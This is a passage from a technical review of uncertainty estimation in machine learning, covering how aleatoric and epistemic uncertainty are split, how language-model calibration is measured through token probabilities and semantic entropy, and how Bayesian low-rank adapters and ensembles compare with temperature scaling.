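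Other measures compare every pair of networks. The expected pairwise KL divergence averages KL(p_i ‖ p_j) over all pairs, including each network with itself. It is 0.24 bits for two networks with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and 3.25 bits for 0.99 and 0.01. It reacts more strongly to disagreement than mutual information does, but it has no upper limit, so one network that gives a class almost no probability can dominate the score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded, avoids this problem but is somewhat less sensitive. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend testing which measure works best for a given ensemble and type of shift.

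### The split in experiments

A good estimate of noise should stay roughly constant as the training set grows, because more examples don't change how noisy the data is. Wimmer and colleagues trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of the four cases. When a network has seen few examples, the average entropy evidently includes some of the network's ignorance as well as the noise in the data.

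The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them nearly square shapes. These are ambiguous, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise. It did for the ensemble, but with the Laplace approximation, most of the increase in uncertainty was epistemic.

The next test used irregular polygons, which belong to neither class and should raise epistemic uncertainty. With the Laplace approximation, the rise was almost entirely epistemic, but with the ensemble, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates both rose, and the total was only about a fifth as large. A developer using these estimates to choose between collecting more data and buying a better camera could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

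Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to 12 methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles, dropout, Laplace and SWAG. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. An image that scored high on one estimate nearly always scored high on the other, so the second estimate added little information.

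Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and networks also learn less about them. To measure this effect, the researchers compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They attribute the rest of the correlation to the formula. The comparison used a related but different way of splitting the uncertainty, so 0.45 is a rough estimate of the unavoidable correlation.

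The ordinary network's uncertainty and its Mahalanobis distance, which come from different sources, were much less correlated, at only 0.15. But a low correlation does not prove that either score measures what we want. Estimates of noise were also only moderately accurate. For almost all the methods, their rank correlation with human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46.

All these networks had finished training on a large dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the results might differ for networks trained on little data, where more of the uncertainty is epistemic.

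### Too many meanings for two words

Bickford Smith and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the terms. Papers use "aleatoric" for the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the average entropy of the sampled models, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data. These quantities can all differ. For example, if we fit a straight line to a curved relation, the errors that remain after unlimited data come from the line's poor fit to the curve as well as from noise.

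One proposal starts from the decision that the prediction is for and the loss that measures its consequences. It defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve, according to the model. With squared error, this is the variance of the prediction, and with negative log-likelihood it is the entropy.

The reducible part is how much this expected loss would fall, on average, if we collected more data in a specified way and updated the model. This definition works for any learning method, including ones without a distribution over weights. The size of the reducible part depends on which data we collect. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction for a realistic number of new examples. This estimate usually requires the model to simulate the new data, so a poor model will also be poor at predicting how much it could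 improve.

For this reason, they keep a model's uncertainty separate from its performance on real outcomes, and insist on testing the model against those outcomes before anyone relies on it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) responds by combining both in a single measure of risk. A bias term compares the model with an external reference, and two other terms describe its uncertainty. The bias term is useful for testing a model, but it can't be computed for a new photograph with an unknown label.

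## Reading uncertainty from a language model's token probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each from a fixed vocabulary that often has 100,000 entries or more. At each step it computes a logit for every entry and applies softmax, as the cat, dog and fox network does with its three classes. We can therefore compute the confidence, margin, entropy, maximum logit and log-sum-exp at each step. But users want to know whether an answer is right, and an answer usually has many tokens.

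The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated after the model has read the question x and the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1}).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. If it starts with "It's" with probability 0.5 and then continues with "Paris" with probability 0.6, the string "It's Paris" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The entropy over all possible strings is harder to compute. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of length 20, so researchers estimate the entropy by sampling some answers and averaging the negative logarithms of their probabilities.

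### Many strings with one meaning

Suppose the model's answers to this question have the following probabilities.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.4 |
| It's Paris | 0.3 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.2 |
| Lyon | 0.1 |

The entropy over the four strings is 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options, and the top string has a probability of only 0.4. But three of the strings give the same answer, Paris. Adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Most of the original entropy came from the choice of wording. Softmax divides probability among strings as it would among mutually exclusive classes such as cat and dog, even though different strings can mean the same thing.

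### Long answers and doubtful words

The product also shrinks as an answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give a probability of 0.36, and a hundred give 0.006, even though no single token was very uncertain. The usual correction is to average the log probabilities over the tokens, which is equivalent to using the perplexity. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it treats all tokens alike. An answer with twenty tokens at 0.93 has almost the same average as one with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and a surname at 0.30. The average therefore barely distinguishes slight uncertainty about the wording throughout an answer from high uncertainty about the one word that matters.

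### Likely text can be false

A token's probability estimates how often that token would come next in text like the training data, and people often write false things, so a false answer can have a high probability. In a quiz question in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 had to choose the last name of an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis, the son of an actor. It chose "Presley", but the right answer was "Perkins".

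A language model can also assign high probabilities to tokens that follow from an earlier mistake. If it has written that the capital of France is Lyon, it may then give "Rhône" a probability close to 1 when naming the city's river. Lyon is on the Rhône, but the answer about the capital is still wrong.

### No fixed test distribution, and sometimes no logits

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction need held-out data that resemble the inputs the model will receive. A hospital can collect scans from its own patients, but a chat assistant may get trivia questions, legal problems and requests for poems. A temperature fitted on trivia may not suit the other requests, and nobody can mark a poem as right or wrong.

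Vocabulary size also rules out some corrections. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) notes that learning a full scaling matrix is computationally infeasible for language models. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix would have 10 billion entries.

A provider may also return only text, without token probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts uncertainty methods by the access they need. Every method it lists that scores a single answer by its token probabilities requires access to the model's internals, while most methods that compare several sampled answers need only the text.

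### Temperature and diversity

Users often lower the temperature to make a model's answers less varied. This always works for a single choice among tokens, since dividing the logits by a lower temperature can't raise the entropy. But Mattei and Loureiro show that it can fail for a whole string, because language models apply the temperature to each token separately.

Their example is a toy model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 0.51, which is almost a coin toss. After a 0, it is 1 with probability only 0.01. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability of starting with 1 from 0.52 to 0.60. The model then reaches the coin toss more often, so the entropy of the two-token text rises from 1.52 to 1.55 bits.

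This increase is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether real language models behave this way. Applying the temperature to the probabilities of whole strings would avoid the problem, but it requires summing over every possible string. The example shows that a temperature fitted to calibrate individual tokens does not necessarily correct the confidence in complete answers.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines a related mismatch, between the entropy of the text a model generates and the model's loss on text written by people. The two should be equal, as they are for a classifier at its best temperature. The mismatch shrinks very slowly as models grow. All current corrections make the text less diverse, although the paper gives theoretical evidence that this trade-off is avoidable.

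### Multiple-choice questions

The classifier methods transfer best when the answer is a single token from a short list. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions with lettered options to Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and read off the probabilities of the letters. Most were base models, trained only to predict the next token. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

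The lettered format was essential because it gives each answer exactly one token. Without the options in the prompt, the model may divide its probability between two versions of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one of the options with "none of the above", a simple way to let a classifier reject all its classes, made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

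Further training can damage this calibration. Kadavath and colleagues also tested models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. These models looked poorly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. OpenAI reported that the tuned GPT-4 was significantly worse calibrated than the base model on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy.

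Results from the same period varied widely between models and tasks. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, but GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% at a similar probability. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found models uncalibrated even in simple settings.

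Kadavath and colleagues extended the approach to open questions by having a model propose an answer, asking it whether that answer was true or false, and using the probability of the token for "True" as its confidence. This works for answers of any length or wording. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, and less so otherwise. The models tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were true, but their estimates improved when the prompt also included several of their other answers to the same question.

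They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their own answers would be correct. A model trained this way on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities on those new tasks were poorly calibrated.

### Calibration over meanings

Most questions have no lettered options. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether a model can be calibrated over the meanings of free-text answers even though its training only concerns tokens. They turned each language model into a classifier as follows:

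1. Ask the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1.
2. Reduce each response to a short answer, and group answers that mean the same. For mathematics, simple rules usually suffice. For trivia, another language model does the grouping.
3. Take the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the 50 responses as the confidence.
4. Compare confidence with accuracy over many questions.

If 45 of 50 responses mean Paris and the other 5 mean Lyon, the prediction is Paris with a confidence of 0.9. The confidence for a single question is only approximate, because an estimate from 50 responses has a standard error of about 0.06 when the true share is 0.7.

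Adjusting a miscalibrated model's probabilities can lower its loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives its top meaning a probability of 0.7. We could lower the probability of every string with that meaning by the same factor, so that they add up to 0.6, and raise all the others to compensate. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a string is the NLL of its meaning plus the NLL of its wording given that meaning. The adjustment changes only the first term, and lowers the average loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

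They then assume that a base model has already made every such improvement that was easy to learn. This is plausible because training minimises the same loss, but they have only partial theoretical support for it.

Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on how the model writes. It can't change the probability of a meaning directly, because it only chooses the next token. To lower the top meaning's probability from 0.7 to 0.6, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

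1 − g + rg,

and rescale the results to sum to one. Here g is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will end up with the top meaning, and r is the factor by which the odds must change, in this case (0.6/0.4)/(0.7/0.3) = 0.64.

| First token | Probability that the answer will mean Paris (g) | Multiplier before rescaling | Multiplier after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
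| The | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Lyon | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |

After "The", the model makes the same kind of adjustment later, when it reaches the city's name. All of this is simple if the model can already estimate g, which means predicting its own answer before writing it, whether or not it knows the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that base models will be calibrated on questions where they can foresee the distribution of their own answers, and that calibration may fail after reinforcement learning or when a model reasons at length before answering.

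### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments with models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They prompted the models to answer with a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

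Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, which fits the idea that calibration depends more on meaning than wording. Models with under a billion parameters were also well calibrated, though they got many more questions wrong. Earlier work found that calibration improves with size, but it measured the probabilities of multiple-choice options.

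The theory may also explain why base models did better than many image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because the error rate is still falling, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers also tested how well models could predict their own answers. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to produce the model's final answers to GSM8K problems immediately. Models that learned this easily were also well calibrated. Those that predicted their answers poorly were mainly models that normally reasoned step by step, since the added weights had to produce the answer without the intermediate steps.

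These results are averages over questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect them not to hold for questions chosen because people commonly get them wrong, such as those in TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but in their test the model could see the answer options.

### After preference training and reasoning

Rewards don't encourage calibration the way NLL does. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that Paris is right 70% of the time and Lyon 30%. If the model answers "Paris" with probability q and "Lyon" otherwise, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so the best policy is to answer "Paris" every time. The share of samples that agree then no longer shows how likely the answer is to be right. Many training methods limit this effect by penalising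 a model for moving too far from its starting point.

In the experiments, many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, still with NLL as the loss, were better calibrated than the third. The third version was trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs, and it was significantly miscalibrated.

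The evidence that reinforcement learning systematically damages calibration is less direct than the paper's abstract suggests. DPO learns from a fixed set of preferences without the trial and error of reinforcement learning, and the other tuned models differed from their base versions in several ways. The results do show that calibration can disappear when training stops using a proper scoring rule.

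Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, also harmed calibration on mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, although many individual attempts were wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts agree, the confidence is only 0.6, even though the answer is almost certainly correct. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems, so no single temperature would correct both.

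The assistants most people use in 2026 have gone through extensive tuning and often reason before they answer. The theory gives no reason to expect their answers to be calibrated, though it doesn't rule this out.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy applies the same grouping to the entropy score. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. It works as follows:

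1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. The usual test puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get p(c) for each meaning c, or use the group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ_c p(c) log p(c).

For the four answers about France, this gives 0.47 bits instead of 1.85. The formula is the ordinary entropy, and only the list of outcomes has changed. If we count samples in step 3, the method doesn't need token probabilities.

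The result depends on how the answers are grouped. "Paris, on the Seine" implies "Paris", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other would separate them and overstate the uncertainty. A looser test might merge answers that differ in an important detail. Long answers are even harder to group, because two biographies may agree on ten facts and differ on the eleventh.

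### Stated confidence and sets of answers

The simplest method for a model without accessible logits is to prompt it for a confidence estimate. A common version first prompts for an answer, then uses a second prompt to get the probability that the answer is right. This number is generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the share of sampled answers that agree.

Conformal methods for text return a set of sampled answers that is meant to contain a correct one with a chosen probability. Ou and colleagues list several that need only the model's text output. The guarantee requires new questions to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, and sampling more answers doesn't help if the model never produces a correct one.

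### Comparisons from 2026

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared 16 scores on five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, from 2025. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer, one can be answered correctly in several ways, and one is too vague to answer without clarification.

They used each score to reject up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the quality of the rest. The table gives the improvement over random rejection as a fraction of the improvement from a perfect ranking, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

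| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Entropy over sampled strings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
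| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density rates an answer by how much probability the model puts on answers with a similar meaning. The degree matrix measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another. Semantic density did best on questions with one right answer, but not on the other kinds of questions.

Grouping responses by meaning added almost nothing here. On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.589, compared with 0.587 for entropy over strings and 0.580 for the sequence probability of a single response. Most of these questions call for a name or a short fact, which can be worded in fewer ways than a full-sentence answer. Sequence probability is therefore a sensible baseline when logits are available, as maximum softmax probability is for images, and it needs no extra samples.

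Every score did worse when a question had several right answers. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and spreads its probability evenly over ten correct answers, each has a probability of 0.1 and the entropy is 3.3 bits, which looks like the score of a model guessing at random. Semantic entropy can't correct this, because "camel" and "scorpion" have different meanings.

Stated confidence varied most in performance between models. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.427 and 0.437 for two much smaller Llama and Gemma models. On questions with several right answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1, but its score fell sharply for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

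Ou and colleagues reached a different ranking when they tested 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming with Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models. Two scores based on agreement between samples did best overall. One of them, the degree matrix, had done worse than plain sequence probability in every column of the table above. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, and Ou and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the task and on whether the model reasons before answering.

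They also report that larger models give lower uncertainty estimates, which they describe as an empirical scaling law. Lower estimates are appropriate only to the extent that larger models make fewer mistakes, so this trend alone doesn't show whether the estimates are well calibrated.

### When consistent answers are consistently wrong

Scores based on sampling depend on a model giving different answers when it doesn't know the right one. This often didn't happen with the vague questions. The models almost never asked for clarification, but settled on one interpretation and often repeated it across samples with high probability. In detailed results for a Gemma model, the estimated uncertainty was lower for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions. Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to a vague question as an error. This is strict, since some users would accept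 a reasonable guess, but a user who meant something else would see no sign of doubt.

A model can also repeat an error across samples. In their 2026 survey of uncertainty in language models, Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all agree on a wrong result. The semantic entropy is close to zero, as it would be for a correct answer, and drawing more samples would only produce the same mistake again.

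In that example, the model's internal features lay near a direction associated with uncertainty, although its answers showed no uncertainty. Liang and colleagues argue that information is lost between the internal features and the token probabilities, and again between the token probabilities and meanings. A detector that reads the features could therefore catch errors that sampling misses, but it needs access to the model and usually labelled answers for training. The example is only an illustration from a model with half a billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often a larger model's features would reveal such an error.

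## Applying Bayesian methods and ensembles to language models

All the scores in the previous section came from a single trained model. An ensemble or a Bayesian method would also show how much an answer depends on the weights that training produced, but this takes a lot of compute for a language model. Variational inference doubles the number of parameters to train, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need 14 billion. A deep ensemble of five would need five pretraining runs, and all five models would have to answer every question. IVON has made variational pretraining workable for a GPT-2 model with 773 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the 7-billion-parameter model.

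Most recent work therefore leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and applies Bayesian methods only to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that these methods are also most useful there. Large pretrained models are fairly well calibrated, but fine-tuned ones are often overconfident, partly because fine-tuning uses far less data.

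### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, fine-tunes a model by adding a small correction to some of its weight matrices. For a fixed pretrained matrix W₀ and an input a, the layer computes

h = W₀a + BAa.

Only A and B are trainable. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

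Yang and colleagues added such adapters to LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights. They adapted its output layer and two matrices in each attention layer, where the model combines information from different tokens. The adapters had about 6 million trainable weights, less than 0.1% of the total.

### Laplace-LoRA and BLoB

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Laplace approximation around the trained adapters. A full curvature matrix for 6 million weights would still have 36 trillion entries, so they use the Kronecker-factored version. Even this is too large in its usual form, because one of the two factors for each adapter matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, as many as the pretrained matrix. They therefore store a low-rank approximation of that factor. To make a prediction, they use the linear approximation described earlier, sample logits from it and average the softmax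 probabilities. Fitting the approximation added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning.

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning, using a modified form of Bayes by Backprop. Each weight in A has a Gaussian distribution, while each weight in B has a single value. If both matrices were random, the noise in their product would disrupt the model early in training, when B should be close to zero.

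The weights in A are independent, but multiplying A by B makes weights in the full matrix correlated. Suppose the rank is 1 and B is the column (1, 2). If a sample raises the first entry of A by 0.1, the two weights in the first column of the full matrix rise together, by 0.1 and 0.2. BLoB therefore represents some of the correlations that an ordinary mean-field approximation ignores.

Both groups tested LLaMA2-7B on the same six multiple-choice or true/false tasks. Winogrande offers two ways to complete a sentence, ARC and OpenBookQA contain science questions with lettered options, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared only the logits of the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, so the language model served as an ordinary classifier. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in per cent, with the first three rows from Yang and colleagues and the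 last three from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Winogrande, small | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Winogrande, medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.8 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.8 | 29.0 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
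| Laplace-LoRA | 4.2 | 16.3 | 33.3 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 9.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Both Bayesian methods greatly reduced overconfidence in their developers' tests, with little change in accuracy. But temperature scaling, with a single temperature, achieved most of the improvement. Averaged over the six tasks, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 18.0% to 6.4%, and Laplace-LoRA cut it to 4.8%. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell from 1.42 to 0.60 with temperature scaling and to 0.57 with Laplace-LoRA. Wang and colleagues' main comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which would have needed held-out data.

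Laplace-LoRA also did much worse on ARC-Easy in the BLoB study, with an ECE of 33.3% instead of 3.4%. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same settings for every task and no validation data, so the method may need careful tuning. BLoB's calibration depends on sampling, as IVON's does. On the small version of Winogrande, BLoB's mean weights alone gave an ECE of 20.6% and an accuracy of 70.9%. Averaging ten samples lowered these to 9.4% and 69.1%.

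An ensemble of separately fine-tuned adapters is a simpler alternative. Yang and colleagues trained three adapters and found only limited gains in calibration. In a test without validation data, the ensemble lowered the ECE on the small version of Winogrande from 31.2% to 24.7%, while Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 2.1%. Adapters trained on the same few examples can all become overconfident, and averaging their predictions corrects this only where they disagree.

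Laplace-LoRA kept its advantage when the test questions differed from the fine-tuning questions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA and tested it on university and professional subjects. Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE from 34% to 16% on computer science, where accuracy was about 45%, and from 35% to 25% on law, where accuracy was about 37%. Even the reduced errors are far too high for anyone to rely on the model's stated confidence.

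### Newer methods and a broader benchmark

Later methods reduce the work further. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to an already trained adapter. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. The tolerance therefore helps determine how uncertain the model appears, much as the dropout rate does in Monte Carlo dropout. ScalaBL (2025) places a vector s between the two adapter matrices and treats only that vector as uncertain. At rank 8, it learns 8 variances for each adapted matrix, while BLoB learns 32,768 for a matrix with 4,096 columns. More recent variants include *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026).

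Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, some of whom also developed ScalaBL, published the most useful comparison so far, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026). They tested these methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including versions that accept images. They found that essentially all earlier work had followed the Laplace-LoRA test procedure, and that fine-tuning adds almost nothing on several of its tasks. On ARC-Challenge, for example, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Such a test leaves little uncertainty for a Bayesian adapter to represent, so the comparison mostly measures how well each method corrects the final probabilities. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and the training-free method at every model size.

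On the small version of Winogrande, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but also raised the NLL from 1.66 to 2.61. The model had learned the task but become badly overconfident, which is the problem Bayesian methods are meant to solve. Samplawski and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning on small sets, while all the methods performed about equally well on large ones.

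The Bayesian methods showed their clearest advantage in active learning. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four equations. Each method started with ten labelled examples and chose ten more in each round. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than the methods with a single adapter. ScalaBL did especially well, and an ensemble of ten adapters also did well. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA failed because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

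The same methods also assigned higher uncertainty to their wrong answers when the researchers added noise to medical images, but temperature scaling again did about as well. The sampling methods needed ten passes through the whole model for each answer. Laplace-LoRA avoided this, but its memory use at prediction time grew steeply with model size. The earlier figure for fine-tuning does not include this memory. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that developers who mainly want a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

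### What the posterior leaves out

A posterior over adapters answers a narrower question than a posterior over a whole model. If Δ stands for the adapter weights and D for the fine-tuning data, the prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ.

The pretrained weights W₀ are the same in every sample, so the integral covers uncertainty about how to adapt the model given the fine-tuning examples, but not uncertainty about what the model learned from its pretraining text. Most of a language model's factual knowledge comes from that text.

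Suppose a pretrained model strongly associates every singer named Elvis with "Presley", like GPT-4 in the earlier quiz question. We then fine-tune ten adapters on school science. Nothing in the science questions corrects this association, so all ten adapted models may answer "Presley" with high confidence. Their agreement would come from the pretrained model they share and wouldn't be evidence that the answer is right.

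The restriction also applies inside each adapted matrix. With B fixed and a rank of 8, BLoB's samples can vary in only 32,768 of the 16.8 million dimensions of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or 0.2%. Matrices without an adapter don't vary at all. The prior is centred on the pretrained weights, which amounts to assuming that they are roughly right.

Limiting the posterior to the adapters is reasonable if the goal is to adapt a model to a small dataset. This limit also explains why the benefits appear when fine-tuning data are scarce and shrink as data accumulate. A well-calibrated base model still captures some uncertainty about pretrained knowledge by spreading probability over several answers. But a posterior over adapters can't reveal whether the pretrained model is confidently wrong.

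Sampling many answers from one model doesn't show how the answers would vary with different weights, since they all come from the same weights. Liang and colleagues note that the standard split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty needs a distribution over parameters, and that a language model's parameters are often too numerous or inaccessible to approximate one. Separately pretrained models would supply some of the missing variation, but if they learned from the same text, they could all repeat an error common in it.

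### Whether disagreement vanishes in larger models

An ensemble of very large models might show too little disagreement even if we had the compute to train it. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from the fact that averages over larger random groups tend to differ less from one another. Suppose half of all training runs produce a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the other half produce one that gives 0.1. We divide many such networks into groups at random, average the predictions within each group and treat each group as one model. The table gives the expected results in bits.

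| Networks in each group | Mutual information between groups | Average entropy of a group's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The total uncertainty is 1 bit in every row. As the groups grow, their averages all approach 0.5 and the disagreement between groups disappears. The members of each group still disagree, but someone who sees only the averages would classify nearly all the uncertainty as noise in the data.

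Kirsch suggests that a large network may behave like one of these groups, because its layers average the outputs of many internal units. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and would understate epistemic uncertainty for the same reason. He tested this in several ways:

- He divided 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups disagreed less about pictures of house numbers and became slightly worse at flagging them as unfamiliar. This confirms the effect of averaging, which nobody disputes, but doesn't show that single networks average internally.
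- He trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied their width. Accuracy stayed about the same, while mutual information fell as the networks grew wider, on familiar and unfamiliar images alike.
- He searched one wide network for ten smaller networks that each classified digits well but used different weights. Together they had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks.
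- He removed the final averaging step from pretrained image classifiers, so that each part of an image gave its own prediction. Disagreement between the parts helped to identify wrong answers in some of the classifiers, but the calibration error of the largest groups was worse. Kirsch calls these results "mixed but promising".

The third experiment shows that a wide network contains different solutions to the same task, which fits the hypothesis. But the search was designed to reward differences, so the experiment doesn't show that the network normally averages those solutions. Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible.

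Some evidence also suggests that the lower disagreement does little harm. In the experiment with digits, the wider ensembles were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, even though their mutual information was lower. Flagging depends on the ranking of the scores, which can stay the same even when all the scores shrink. Kirsch cites an earlier study that found significantly worse detection with wider networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the effect probably depends on the task.

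Theory doesn't imply that width must remove epistemic uncertainty either. The function an infinitely wide network learns generally still depends on its random starting weights, although Kirsch points to a result that such networks all learn the same function under certain conditions. The infinitely wide Bayesian network that Foong and colleagues used as a reference also remained uncertain between clusters of data.

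None of Kirsch's experiments used a language model. Ou and colleagues found lower uncertainty estimates in larger language models, but this doesn't establish a collapse, because larger models also tend to be more accurate. A better test would compare models of different sizes on questions they answer equally badly. If the larger models disagreed less on those questions, their agreement would be misleading.

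### Disagreement about wording

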